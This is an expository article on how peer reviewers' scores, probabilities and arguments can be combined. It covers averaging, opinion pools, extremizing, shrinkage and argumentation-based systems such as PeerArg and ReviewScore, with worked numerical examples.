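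## What pooling theory says an average leaves out

Averaging comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give a paper scores of *a* and *b*, and its true quality is *t*. Then

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *t*)² = ½(*a* − *t*)² + ½(*b* − *t*)² − ((*a* − *b*)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of the average score. On the right, the first two terms add up to the reviewers' average squared error, and the term after the minus sign measures how far apart their scores are. That term is never negative, so the squared error of the average score is never larger than the reviewers' average squared error. If the scores are 8 and 4 and the true quality is 5, the reviewers' squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean score is 6, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 equals the subtracted term, ((8 − 4)/2)².

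With more reviewers, the last term becomes the variance of their scores. Averaging helps less when reviewers share an error, because they disagree less, but it never hurts.

The guarantee only compares the average with a typical reviewer, and the best reviewer may be much closer to the paper's true quality. It also applies only to squared error, not to decisions. If a paper's quality is 7 and the acceptance line is 6, scores of 7, 7 and 3 average 5.67, which is below the line even though two of the three reviewers correctly scored the paper above it.

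A harder test is to compare averaging with the estimate someone could make after seeing all the reviewers' evidence. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) start from the prior, the estimate people would make before looking at the particular case. They work out how much of the reduction in squared error from seeing all the experts' evidence different pooling rules can guarantee. They assume, roughly, that each further expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's.

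| Number of experts | One expert picked at random | Average | Average moved away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |

With three experts, no rule that uses only their estimates can guarantee recovering more than 56% of what they jointly know. In the worst case, averaging recovers only about half, which is close to that limit.

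If their assumption fails, no rule can guarantee anything. In one example, two experts each see a random bit, and the answer depends on whether the bits match. Each bit is useless alone, so both experts say 50%, and no formula can extract the answer from two 50%s. Similarly, one peer reviewer might know that a theorem needs a certain condition, while another knows that the paper's data violate it. Neither sees a problem, so both give high scores. An area chair could put the two facts together if the reviews mentioned both.

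### Three ways to pool probabilities

Most pooling theory deals with probabilities, so suppose each reviewer states the probability that a paper's main theorem is correct. An opinion pool is a formula that merges these probabilities into one. Genest and Zidek published the classic survey in 1986. Dietrich and List compare three kinds of pool in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). For a yes-or-no question, these pools are easiest to write with odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

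- **Linear pool.** Average the probabilities: *p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.
- **Logarithmic pool.** Take the geometric average of the odds: *o* = *o*₁^*w*₁ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ, again with weights that add up to 1.
- **Multiplicative pool.** Multiply the odds, then divide by the prior odds *o*₀ once for every expert after the first: *o* = *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ / *o*₀^(*n* − 1). This version assumes that all the experts started from the same prior.

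If there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools meet both of these requirements: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts any opinion that all members share. The first requirement resembles the systematicity condition in List and Pettit's theorem about votes. For yes-or-no judgments, conditions of this kind typically leave only dictatorship, in which one member decides everything, but for probabilities they also allow averaging.

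But averaging probabilities brings back a mild form of the doctrinal paradox. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper an 80% chance of being sound and an 80% chance of being novel, another gives it 40% for each, and both treat the two questions as independent. The first reviewer then gives it a 64% chance of being both and the second gives it 16%, which average to 40%. Averaging each criterion first and then multiplying gives 60% × 60%, or 36%. Dietrich and List note that the other two pooling methods don't solve this problem in general either.

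The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new information arrives. Suppose two reviewers put the chance that a theorem is correct at 90% and 30%. Both then learn that a computer has verified a key lemma, which is four times as likely if the theorem is correct as if it is not. The linear pool gives 86% if the conference pools the opinions before accounting for the news, but 80% if the reviewers update first. The logarithmic pool gives 89% either way. Someone could therefore change the linear pool's result by choosing when to release the information.

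When only one reviewer learns something new, the pooled result shouldn't depend on whether that reviewer updates before the pooling or tells the whole group afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling meets this condition.

### Two experts who both say 70%

Which of these pools to use depends on what the experts' opinions are based on. Suppose the prior is even, and two experts each put the chance that a theorem is correct at 70%. If they saw the same evidence and read it the same way, the second opinion adds nothing, and the answer is 70%. If their evidence was independent, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1 to (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 84%.

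Linear and logarithmic pools give 70% in both cases, and the multiplicative pool gives 84% in both. A formula that takes only the two numbers can't be right in both cases, because the numbers are the same. The reviewers' written reasons might help tell the cases apart. If both reviewers say they checked the second lemma and skimmed the rest, the combined estimate should stay near 70%. If one worked through the proof and the other tested the theorem on known examples, it should be closer to 84%.

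Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that an average goes wrong because it counts the prior twice. As an example of one of their models, suppose a paper proposes a new method, and at first any success rate seems equally likely. Two reviewers each try the method on two problems, and it works every time. Each reviewer should then expect it to work on the next problem with probability (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 75%, which gives equal weight to the prior and the reviewer's own tests. Someone who knew about all four successes would expect (1 + 4)/(2 + 4) = 83%, with only a third of the weight on the prior, but the average of the two reviewers is still 75%. If both reviewers had tried one of the same problems, there would be only three different tests, and the right answer would be (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 80%.

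The prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 90% of theorems in a field turn out to be correct, and two reviewers with independent evidence both say 70%. Both are below the 90% base rate, so each reviewer has found grounds for doubt. The combined odds are (7/3)² / 9 = 0.60, or a probability of 38%, so the theorem is probably wrong even though the average is 70%.

Averaging also gives too much weight to what everybody knows, which Peker (2022) calls the shared-information problem. Suppose three reviewers have all formed the same impression from the abstract, and each has also checked a different part of the paper. If the four pieces of evidence are equally good, each deserves a quarter of the weight. But a reviewer who sees only two of them sensibly gives each half the weight, so when the conference averages the three scores, the abstract gets half the weight and each check only a sixth.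 Peker's remedy is to reward experts for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own, so that they give more weight to what only they know. A conference can't easily do this, because nobody observes the outcome needed to measure that accuracy.

AI forecasting provides some evidence that reasons contain information missing from the numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to revise another AI system's forecasts on groups of related questions. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. When the model saw the forecasts without the written reasoning behind them, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The difference doesn't prove that the model noticed overlapping evidence, since the reasoning also contained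 facts about the events.

### Making the average more extreme

Forecasters usually can't tell how much of their evidence overlaps, but they can learn from experience how much too close to 50% their averages tend to be. Moving the pooled probability away from 50% to correct for this is called extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons for it. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. Forecasters also give probabilities closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the available information, and averaging keeps that caution even though the group has more of the information than any one member.

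A common formula multiplies the average log-odds by a factor *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*d*/*n*) × [log *o*₁ + … + log *o*ₙ].

With *d* = 1, this is the logarithmic pool with equal weights. With *d* = *n* and an even prior, it is the multiplicative pool. Values in between correspond to partly overlapping evidence. If two experts each estimate 70%, *d* = √3 (about 1.73) gives a pooled estimate of 81%.

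*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and the formula beat several widely used rules. Researchers who choose the factor after seeing the outcomes will overstate its benefit, so fixing it in advance makes a fairer test. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) took √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory and applied it to the average of ten runs of an AI forecaster. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a 5.6% improvement. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, but the factor makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse.

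Yuan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found the opposite a year later. Extremizing by the same factor made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while pulling each forecast towards the average for related questions improved it by 0.9%. But they extremized single runs of the AI system, not averages of ten. The main argument for extremizing doesn't apply to a single forecast, because it doesn't combine evidence held by different forecasters. They also used a different model, and models may differ in how much they hedge.

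There is no theoretical reason to expect one extremizing factor to work everywhere. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that with three experts, no fixed factor can guarantee more than 75% of the possible improvement both when the experts have identical evidence and when their evidence is independent. Lichtendahl and colleagues criticise the usual formulas as rules of thumb that don't follow from a model of what the experts know. In their own models, shared information reduces the need to extremize, and the right answer is sometimes less extreme than the average.

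They also object to treating 50% as the middle. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, though it is closer to 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise recommend moving the average away from the typical outcome. By that standard, if 90% of theorems in a field are correct, two reviewers who each give a theorem a 70% chance of being correct are pessimistic. The usual formula would wrongly raise their average by moving it away from 50%.

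### Why noisy scores need the opposite correction

Statisticians often advise the reverse of extremizing, which is to pull a noisy score towards the overall average. A paper with an unusually high mean score probably had some luck with its reviewers. If reviewers' errors are independent, the best estimate is

typical score + reliability × (paper's mean score − typical score).

At ICLR 2027, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.19, and the mean of three reviews had a reliability of 0.41. A paper whose mean is one point above the typical score is therefore probably only about 0.41 points better than a typical paper.

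Shrinking an average and extremizing it can lead to the same estimate, because they apply to different kinds of report. Raw scores make no allowance for the reviewer's own error, so their average needs shrinking toward the typical score. A good forecaster who says 70% has already made that allowance. If reviewers did the same, each would report only 0.19 of the distance between the typical score and their impression, because that is how much weight one review deserves. The average of three such reports would be too cautious, since three reviewers together are less error-prone than one. Multiplying its distance from the typical score by *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) corrects this, where *k* is the number of reviews and *r* is the correlation between them. Here the multiplier is 3/1.38 = 2.17, and 0.19 × 2.17 = 0.41, the same fraction that shrinking the raw average gives.

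Forecasters can find out which correction they need by checking past forecasts against outcomes, but you can't work out the right correction from reviewers' scores alone, because nobody knows how much each reviewer has already allowed for error.

### What changes for a conference

A conference that ranks its papers can mostly ignore this problem. Multiplying every paper's distance from the typical score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, whether the factor is 0.41 or 2.17. So even if extremizing improved review scores as much as it improves forecasts, it would not improve the conference's choice of papers.

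The order can change if papers have different numbers of reviews. With a correlation of 0.19, two reviews have a reliability of 0.32 and five have 0.54. A paper that averages 2 points above the typical score with two reviews is probably 0.64 points better than a typical paper. One that averages 1.5 points above it with five reviews is probably 0.81 points better, so it should rank higher.

Extremizing can also matter when a funder or journal accepts any submission that is probably good enough. Suppose a quarter of submissions deserve acceptance, and two reviewers with independent evidence each give a paper a 40% chance of being one of them. Both think it probably isn't good enough, but each has found evidence that raises its chance above 25%. The combined odds are (2/3)² / (1/3) = 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

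The choice of pool, unlike extremizing, can reorder papers that have the same number of reviews:

| Reviewers' probabilities that the paper is correct | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 99% and 30% | 64.5% | 87% |

The first paper ranks higher under the linear pool and the second under the logarithmic pool. Going from 70% to 99% raises the odds from about 2 to 1 to 99 to 1, which takes very strong evidence, but in the linear pool it counts the same as any other 29-point difference.

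This matters most when a reviewer reports a broken proof. If two reviewers give a theorem a 70% chance of being correct and the third is 99% sure it is wrong, the linear pool gives it a 47% chance and the logarithmic pool 28%. The lower figure is better if the third reviewer has found a real error, but if they misread the proof, the logarithmic pool has given the most influence to the most mistaken reviewer. If one reviewer says 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 0% whatever the others say, so Dietrich and List allow only probabilities above zero.

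The logarithmic pool therefore suits people who are right 99% of the time when they say they are 99% sure. Forecasters can learn this from feedback, but reviewers seldom get any. Review forms also rarely let reviewers express such strong evidence. A reviewer may give the lowest score on a four-point scale because they found a fatal error or just because they didn't like the paper.

Conferences could ask reviewers for probabilities on questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a proof is correct. Questions about novelty or importance may have no correct answer, in which case a pooled opinion is more of a compromise between tastes. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth. It is therefore a reasonable way to combine tastes, but a poor way to check proofs.

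### Weighting reviewers by respect or agreement

One way to set the weights in a pool is to let the reviewers choose them. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each member of a group sees everyone's opinions and decides how much weight to give each person, including themselves. Each member then replaces their own opinion with the weighted average, and the group repeats this with the same weights. If everyone gives everyone some weight, the opinions converge.

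Suppose Anna gives a paper 7 and Ben gives it 4. They then revise their scores in rounds. Each time, Anna puts 80% of the weight on her own current score and 20% on Ben's, while Ben puts 60% on his own and 40% on Anna's. Their scores are 6.4 and 5.2 after one round, 6.16 and 5.68 after two, and eventually converge to 6. This is the same result as a linear pool that gives Anna's original score two thirds of the weight and Ben's one third.

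Lehrer and Wagner built a theory of rational consensus on linear pooling in 1981. Its appeal is that people who respect each other's judgment should let it affect their own. But the method also gives stubborn people more influence. If Anna puts 95% of the weight on herself, the pair end at 6.67, although nobody has learned anything new about the paper.

*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) avoids this by calculating the weights from the reviews. Each reviewer gives more weight to reviews that are closer to their own, and DeGroot's procedure then combines everyone's scores using these weights. In the paper's example, three reviewers score a submission from 0 to 4 on three criteria and give it (0, 1, 3), (0, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 4). The two similar reviewers end up with weights of 0.339 each and the third with 0.322. The result is (1.29, 2.31,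 3.32), very close to the ordinary average of (1.33, 2.33, 3.33).

They tested it with three groups of 50 online workers, who rated three short texts on grammar, clarity and relevance from 0 to 2, giving 27 comparisons. The correct answers were the median ratings of five professors and tutors. The closeness-weighted result was nearer to the correct answer than the average was in 20 cases, equally near in one and further away in six. Workers who agreed more with their group also tended to make smaller errors, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.79.

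The exceptions show that weighting by closeness strengthens the larger camp, which helps only if that camp is right. One question was whether a children's poem about a cow could be part of a love poem. In two of the groups, the published error rates imply that 27 and 29 of the 50 workers gave the same wrong answer. The method gave these majorities extra weight, and its error was larger than the average's. In the remaining group, only 20 workers made that mistake, and the method did slightly better than the average. Most people can tell whether a string of random words makes sense, but in peer review the larger camp may be wrong, since perhaps only one reviewer in ten would notice a broken proof.

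Pooling theory suggests giving less weight, not more, to reviewers who agree because they share evidence or errors. Suppose three reviews are equally accurate, but the errors of two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The most accurate weighted average gives those two reviews a weight of 0.29 each and the independent one 0.43. Two reviews from similar AI models and one from a person would probably fit this pattern. Weighting by closeness would favour the AI reviews, even though the human review should count for more than a third of the total.

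## Combining the reviewers' arguments by formula

Some researchers have tried to combine reviewers' written arguments as mechanically as averaging combines scores. They list the arguments in the reviews, record which ones support or attack which others, and calculate a verdict.

### Arguments that attack each other

The idea goes back to 1995, when the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and looking only at which ones attack which. In the example of the suspect proof, the first argument is that the paper deserves acceptance. The third reviewer's claim that the proof has a flaw attacks that argument. If the authors reply that the reviewer misread the proof, their reply attacks the reviewer's claim.

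A procedure known as grounded semantics then settles which arguments stand. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) explains it with a similar case, in which a reviewer objects that the authors tested two methods under different conditions, and the authors show that the reviewer consulted an outdated protocol. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
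3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all fallen, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

No argument attacks the authors' reply about the proof, so the reply is accepted, the claim that the proof is flawed is rejected, and the paper is accepted. If the reviewer then answers the reply and the authors don't respond, the claim is accepted again and the paper is rejected. Two arguments that attack only each other remain undecided.

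*Argument Identification for Neuro-Symbolic Dispute Resolution in Scientific Peer Review* (Baimuratov, Karpovich and colleagues, 2024) applied Dung's approach to 88 peer reviews from the publisher MDPI. Annotators marked who made each argument and what it attacked. In one case, a reviewer found some examples about archaea hard to follow, and another wanted the paper to mention a new resource for discovering genes. Its authors rewrote the passages and added a paragraph, which defeated both objections and made the paper acceptable under Dung's approach.

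This approach treats all objections alike, so an unanswered complaint about the reference list defeats a paper just as a broken proof does. MDPI eventually accepted every paper in the collection, although in 46.6% of cases the reviewers' concerns had not all been fully resolved. Baimuratov and colleagues think a more systematic check could improve published work, though they concede that some of these concerns may have been minor. The approach also favours whoever writes last, because a reply such as "We have rephrased the paragraphs" defeats an objection even if the new paragraphs are no clearer.

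### Adding support and weights

An argument graph (technically a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF) deals with the first problem by giving each argument a starting weight between 0 and 1 and letting arguments support each other as well as attack. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its starting weight and the final strengths of the arguments that support or attack it.

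A standard choice is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It first merges the strengths of an argument's supporters into one number, and does the same for its attackers. If the strengths are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ, the merged number is

1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₖ),

or 0 if there are none. This is also the probability that at least one of *k* independent events happens, so the formula in effect treats every supporter as a separate reason. Now let *w* be the argument's starting weight, *S* the merged support and *A* the merged attack. The final strength is

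*w* + (1 − *w*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*, and

*w* − *w*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger.

An argument's strength rises from its starting weight towards 1 if the support for it outweighs the attacks on it, and falls towards 0 if the attacks outweigh the support. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks, which keep their starting weights, and works up to the decision.

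Suppose the decision to accept the example paper starts at a neutral 0.5, and the conference accepts papers that end above 0.5. The two favourable reviewers each make an argument of strength 0.6, and the alleged flaw has a strength of 0.8. The favourable arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is 0.04 more than that of the alleged flaw. The paper scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 and is accepted.

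But both reviewers may have praised the paper for the same reason, that its theorem settles an open question. Then there is only one favourable argument, the attack exceeds it by 0.2, and the paper scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. As with two experts who both say 70%, the right answer depends on whether the second opinion adds anything to the first.

Now suppose the authors rebut the objection, with a strength of 0.9, by pointing to an assumption that the reviewer overlooked. The objection's strength drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. With the favourable arguments still merged, the paper scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.76.

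A graph can also represent a flaw that undermines the praise. If the theorem is false, it doesn't settle the open question. If nobody has rebutted the flaw and it attacks both the favourable argument and the decision, the favourable argument drops to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the paper's score to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.12) = 0.16. A good area chair likewise gives two 7s little weight when a paper has a fatal flaw, which no average of the scores can do.

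The choice of formula also affects the result. DF-QuAD replaced an older formula, QuAD, which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) still uses. QuAD calculates one result from the attackers and another from the supporters, and averages them if an argument has both. If the flaw is the only argument attached to a decision that starts at 0.5, QuAD gives the decision 0.10. Adding a supporter with a strength of zero raises that to 0.30, although a worthless argument should change nothing. DF-QuAD, where "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free", gives 0.10 in both cases.

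Other formulas avoid such jumps but still give different results from DF-QuAD. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes one, the quadratic energy model, which adds the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) formula, named after a simple kind of neural network, adds the same total to the argument's log-odds.

| The example paper | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | MLP |
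|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable arguments counted separately | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Favourable arguments merged | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Merged, and the authors rebut the flaw | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.495 |

All three formulas agree on the first two rows. After the rebuttal, DF-QuAD accepts the paper comfortably, quadratic energy only just accepts it, and MLP still rejects it. The rebuttal leaves the flaw with a strength of 0.08 under DF-QuAD, 0.44 under quadratic energy and 0.62 under MLP. If the rebuttal deserves its 0.9, DF-QuAD's result seems the most sensible here, but one example can't show which formula suits peer review in general.

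### PeerArg

Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni (2024), in *PeerArg*, made the most direct attempt to combine reviews this way. Their system predicts a paper's fate from its reviews:

1. A small language model, Mistral 7B, assigns each sentence of a review to one or more of seven aspects: appropriateness, clarity, novelty, soundness, comparison with earlier work, substance and impact.
2. Another model, trained on Twitter posts, labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral. Positive sentences support their aspects and negative ones attack them. A sentence's starting weight is either 0.5 or the model's confidence in the label.
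3. DF-QuAD or the MLP formula calculates each aspect's strength. By default, aspects start at 0.5. An aspect that ends below 0.5 attacks the decision and any other supports it, with a weight of twice its distance from 0.5.
4. The same formula calculates the strength of the decision, which gives one number per review.
5. The system drops the sentences and combines the reviews. It either averages each aspect across reviewers and builds a new graph from the averages, or turns each review's decision strength into a vote.

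Suppose the third reviewer's only relevant sentence reports the flaw, and the model classifies it as negative with 80% confidence. Soundness falls from 0.5 to 0.10 and attacks the decision with a weight of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the review as a whole gets a value of 0.10. If each of the other reviewers wrote one sentence praising the paper's novelty, and the model classifies it as positive with 60% confidence, each of their reviews gets a value of 0.80.

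Sukpanichnant and colleagues tried every combination of settings on reviews from ICLR 2018 and from ACL 2017, a computational linguistics conference. They then tested the four best combinations on reviews from medical journals. For ACL, they also tried using the reviewers' aspect scores as the aspects' starting weights. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each setting predicted correctly.

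| How PeerArg combines the reviews | ICLR 2018 | ACL 2017 | ACL 2017 with aspect scores | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of accept and reject votes | 76.6 | 60.9 | 46.9 | 60.1 |
| New graph from averaged aspects | 74.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 68.3 |
| Accept only if every review is favourable | 50.7 | 44.8 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| Sum of votes from −2 to +2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 68.1 |

They consider the last setting the best overall because it does reasonably well everywhere. The first setting uses the MLP formula, and the others use DF-QuAD.

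For comparison, they gave Mistral 7B the reviews directly, with four other papers' reviews and decisions as examples, and asked it for a decision. They compared the systems by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected papers. An F1 score combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A system therefore can't get a high macro F1 by always predicting the more common outcome. Mistral's macro F1 was 72.5% for ICLR, 58% for ACL and 59.5% for the medical journals, and PeerArg's best overall setting beat it on all three. These figures can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

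A system can beat a small language model without being very good. The obvious baseline is the mean score, which Sukpanichnant and colleagues didn't test. It would be hard to beat, because Huang found that ICLR's decisions follow the mean closely. Matching area chairs' decisions also doesn't prove that a system's decisions are good, and it may not even require the reviewers' reasons. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that negative comments sharply reduce a paper's chances at ICLR, so a program that measures tone should predict decisions fairly well.

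PeerArg relies heavily on tone. If its sentiment model classifies "the main proof has a flaw" and "the introduction is too long" as negative with equal confidence, the two sentences count equally against the paper. The first criticises soundness and the second clarity, but PeerArg gives all aspects equal weight in the decision, a weakness it shares with averaging and voting.

Once the system has dropped the sentences, it can no longer tell whether one reviewer's argument answers another's. The best overall setting is then close to averaging. It converts each review to a whole number from −2 (strong reject) to +2 (strong accept) and accepts the paper if the sum is positive. The example paper gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and is accepted, whether or not the flaw is real. If the favourable reviews had strengths of 0.79 instead of 0.80, they would have counted as 1 each, and the paper would have been rejected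 with a sum of zero. A plain average of the three strengths would only have fallen from 0.57 to 0.56.

The setting that builds a new graph keeps more of the structure, but it counts reviewers who don't mention an aspect as neutral on it. If two reviewers don't mention soundness, each contributes a 0.5, and averaging these with the third reviewer's 0.10 gives 0.37. The flaw's weight drops from 0.8 to 0.27 because only one of the three mentioned it. Sukpanichnant and colleagues plan to carry the sentences through to the merging step, which would improve the method if the system could then identify which sentences answer or repeat each other.

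*Automatic Paper Reviewing with Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning over LLM-Simulated Reviewer-Author Debates* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much links between opinions help predict decisions. Its system has AI models play three reviewers and an author, records which opinions agree, disagree or answer each other, and trains a neural network on the resulting graphs. The network predicted 70.3% of ICLR decisions correctly for 2023, 66.1% for 2024 and 71.7% for 2025. Always predicting acceptance would have been right for 56%, 58% and 53% of the same papers.

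Removing the links between reviewers' opinions lowered the system's accuracy by only 2.2, 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points in the three years, or six papers, one paper and eight papers. Removing the paper's title lowered it more in every year, with the largest drop, 5.2 points, in 2025. Most of the system's success therefore didn't depend on the links. The debates were simulated, though, so links between real reviewers' arguments might be more informative.

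### Merging points that several reviewers make

PeerArg has no way to recognise that two reviewers have made the same point. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, supply this step, though they built it to combine AI systems' arguments about future events. Their algorithm takes several argument graphs about the same claim and merges them from the top down:

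1. Start with the claim, and combine the starting weights that the sources gave it.
2. Compare the arguments directly attached to the claim, supporters with supporters and attackers with attackers. Merge any two whose similarity is at least 0.5.
3. Give each merged argument the average of the original weights, or alternatively the largest.
4. Move down a level and compare the arguments attached to each merged argument in the same way. A reply to one version of a point thereby becomes a reply to the merged point.
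5. Repeat until no levels remain, then calculate the claim's strength with DF-QuAD.

To measure similarity, a language model turns each argument into a list of numbers, and the program checks how closely two lists point in the same direction. Gorur and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 because it worked best in early trials.

For a conference, this would merge the two reviewers' praise for settling an open question into one argument and lower the example paper's score from 0.52 to 0.40. But averaging the weights can raise a paper's score when a second reviewer points out the same flaw. Suppose one of the favourable reviewers also mentions the flaw in passing, with a weight of 0.2. The merged flaw gets a weight of 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2, and the paper's score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, which is enough for acceptance. Taking the largest weight instead leaves the score at 0.40.

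Two arguments can also be worded similarly but rest on different evidence. Two reviewers may both write "the proof is correct" after checking it independently, so the second check deserves some credit. "The proof of Lemma 2 fails" and "the proof of Lemma 3 fails" look almost identical but describe different flaws.

Gorur and colleagues tested the algorithm on 2,923 forecasting claims from the site Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when they merged arguments from Llama 3 with those from one other small language model. Without using outside sources, each model wrote one argument for the claim and one against and estimated the starting weights, which the algorithm averaged.

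| Llama 3's partner | Good Judgment Open: Llama 3 / partner / merged | Metaculus: Llama 3 / partner / merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 75 / 70 / 75 | 65 / 74 / 74 |
| Mistral | 75 / 71 / 75 | 65 / 70 / 70 |
| Gemma | 75 / 57 / 76 | 65 / 73 / 66 |
| Gemma 2 | 75 / 77 / 78 | 65 / 66 / 66 |

The merged graph beat both models in two of these eight cases, matched the better model in five and did worse than the better model in one. That is useful if nobody knows in advance which model is better. Merging did worse in other settings. When every claim started at 0.5, Llama 3 alone was right on 81% of the Metaculus questions, but merging it with each of the four partners lowered accuracy to between 61% and 68%. Adding a second layer of arguments often made results worse, perhaps because the models wrote irrelevant ones.

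Gorur and colleagues report that averaging weights usually worked better than taking the largest weight. Adding a third source often helped, although three sources together didn't always beat the best single source. They compared the merged graphs with single systems but not with a plain average of the systems' answers, so the results don't show that merging arguments beats averaging numbers, even in forecasting.

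### Judging whether an objection deserves its weight

The formulas take each argument's starting weight as given. For peer review, researchers have tried setting it from the text, either by rating how well the reviewer argues the point or by checking whether the argument's premises are true.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used the first approach to write meta-reviews, the summaries in which area chairs explain their recommendations. A language model first extracts the reviewers' opinions on each aspect of a paper. Positive and negative opinions conflicted on novelty in 54% of papers, on soundness in 42% and on compliance with the rules in 8%.

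When opinions on an aspect clash, GPT-4o mini rates each one from 1 to 5 for specificity, rationality, justification and academic plausibility. The method rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. An opinion with an average of 0.5 or more gets a weight of 1. A weaker one gets

1 / (1 + *e*^(−5(1 − *d*))),

where *d* is how far it falls short of 0.5, divided by the largest shortfall on that aspect. The method then multiplies this weight by a rating for the whole review and gives the weighted opinions to another language model, which writes the meta-review.

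The formula protects minority opinions, because even the worst-supported one keeps half its weight before the adjustment for the whole review. But a one-point drop in one of the four ratings can halve an opinion's weight. If only one opinion falls below 0.5, it has the largest shortfall, so *d* is 1 and its weight is 0.5, even if it is only just below 0.5.

The resulting meta-reviews were somewhat closer to those area chairs had written, with a word overlap of 27.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 26.9 for the best earlier method. For the third of papers with the most conflict, the figures were 28.0 and 25.7. Two people also compared meta-reviews for 104 papers without knowing which method had produced them. They rated this method's handling of disagreements at 4.21 out of 5 and the next-best method's at 3.08.

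It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. In one test, giving every opinion equal weight lowered the overlap by 5.2 points. In another, on 100 papers, hiding the weights and shuffling the opinions lowered it by only 1.3 points. Neither test measured whether the method leads to better decisions.

The ratings also measure how well a reviewer argues, not whether the reviewer is right. On 200 opinions, they had a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings of argument quality. But a detailed, confident misreading of a proof can score highly, while "I don't believe Lemma 3" scores poorly even if Lemma 3 is false. Wang, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underweight a dissenter who has found an important flaw.

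Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, check the facts instead. They call a criticism misinformed if it is wrong or rests on a false premise about the paper, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. Fifteen graduate students went through the reviews of 40 ICLR submissions and found that 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. These judgments were hard to make. Each point was rated by three students, and even after rechecking, agreement in a typical group was only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

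The method breaks each criticism into its premises, including unstated ones. The objection to the example proof might become "the proof applies Lemma 2 to an unbounded function", "Lemma 2 holds only for bounded functions" and "the paper gives no other argument for this step". If the paper says earlier that all its functions are bounded, the first premise is false and the objection fails.

A language model writes out the premises behind a reviewer's criticism and translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks that the conclusion follows. The language model also checks that the result still matches what the reviewer meant. If either check fails, it tries again, up to ten times. Other models then rate each premise against the paper or other relevant knowledge, and the criticism counts as misinformed if any premise is false.

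Judging the premises of each criticism, instead of the criticism as a whole, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score from 0.14 to 0.47. Across all kinds of review points, the eight models scored between 0.38 and 0.48. A model that found half of the misinformed points, and was wrong about half of the points it flagged, would score 0.5. The models are too unreliable to discard objections automatically, but they could help an area chair decide which objections to check.

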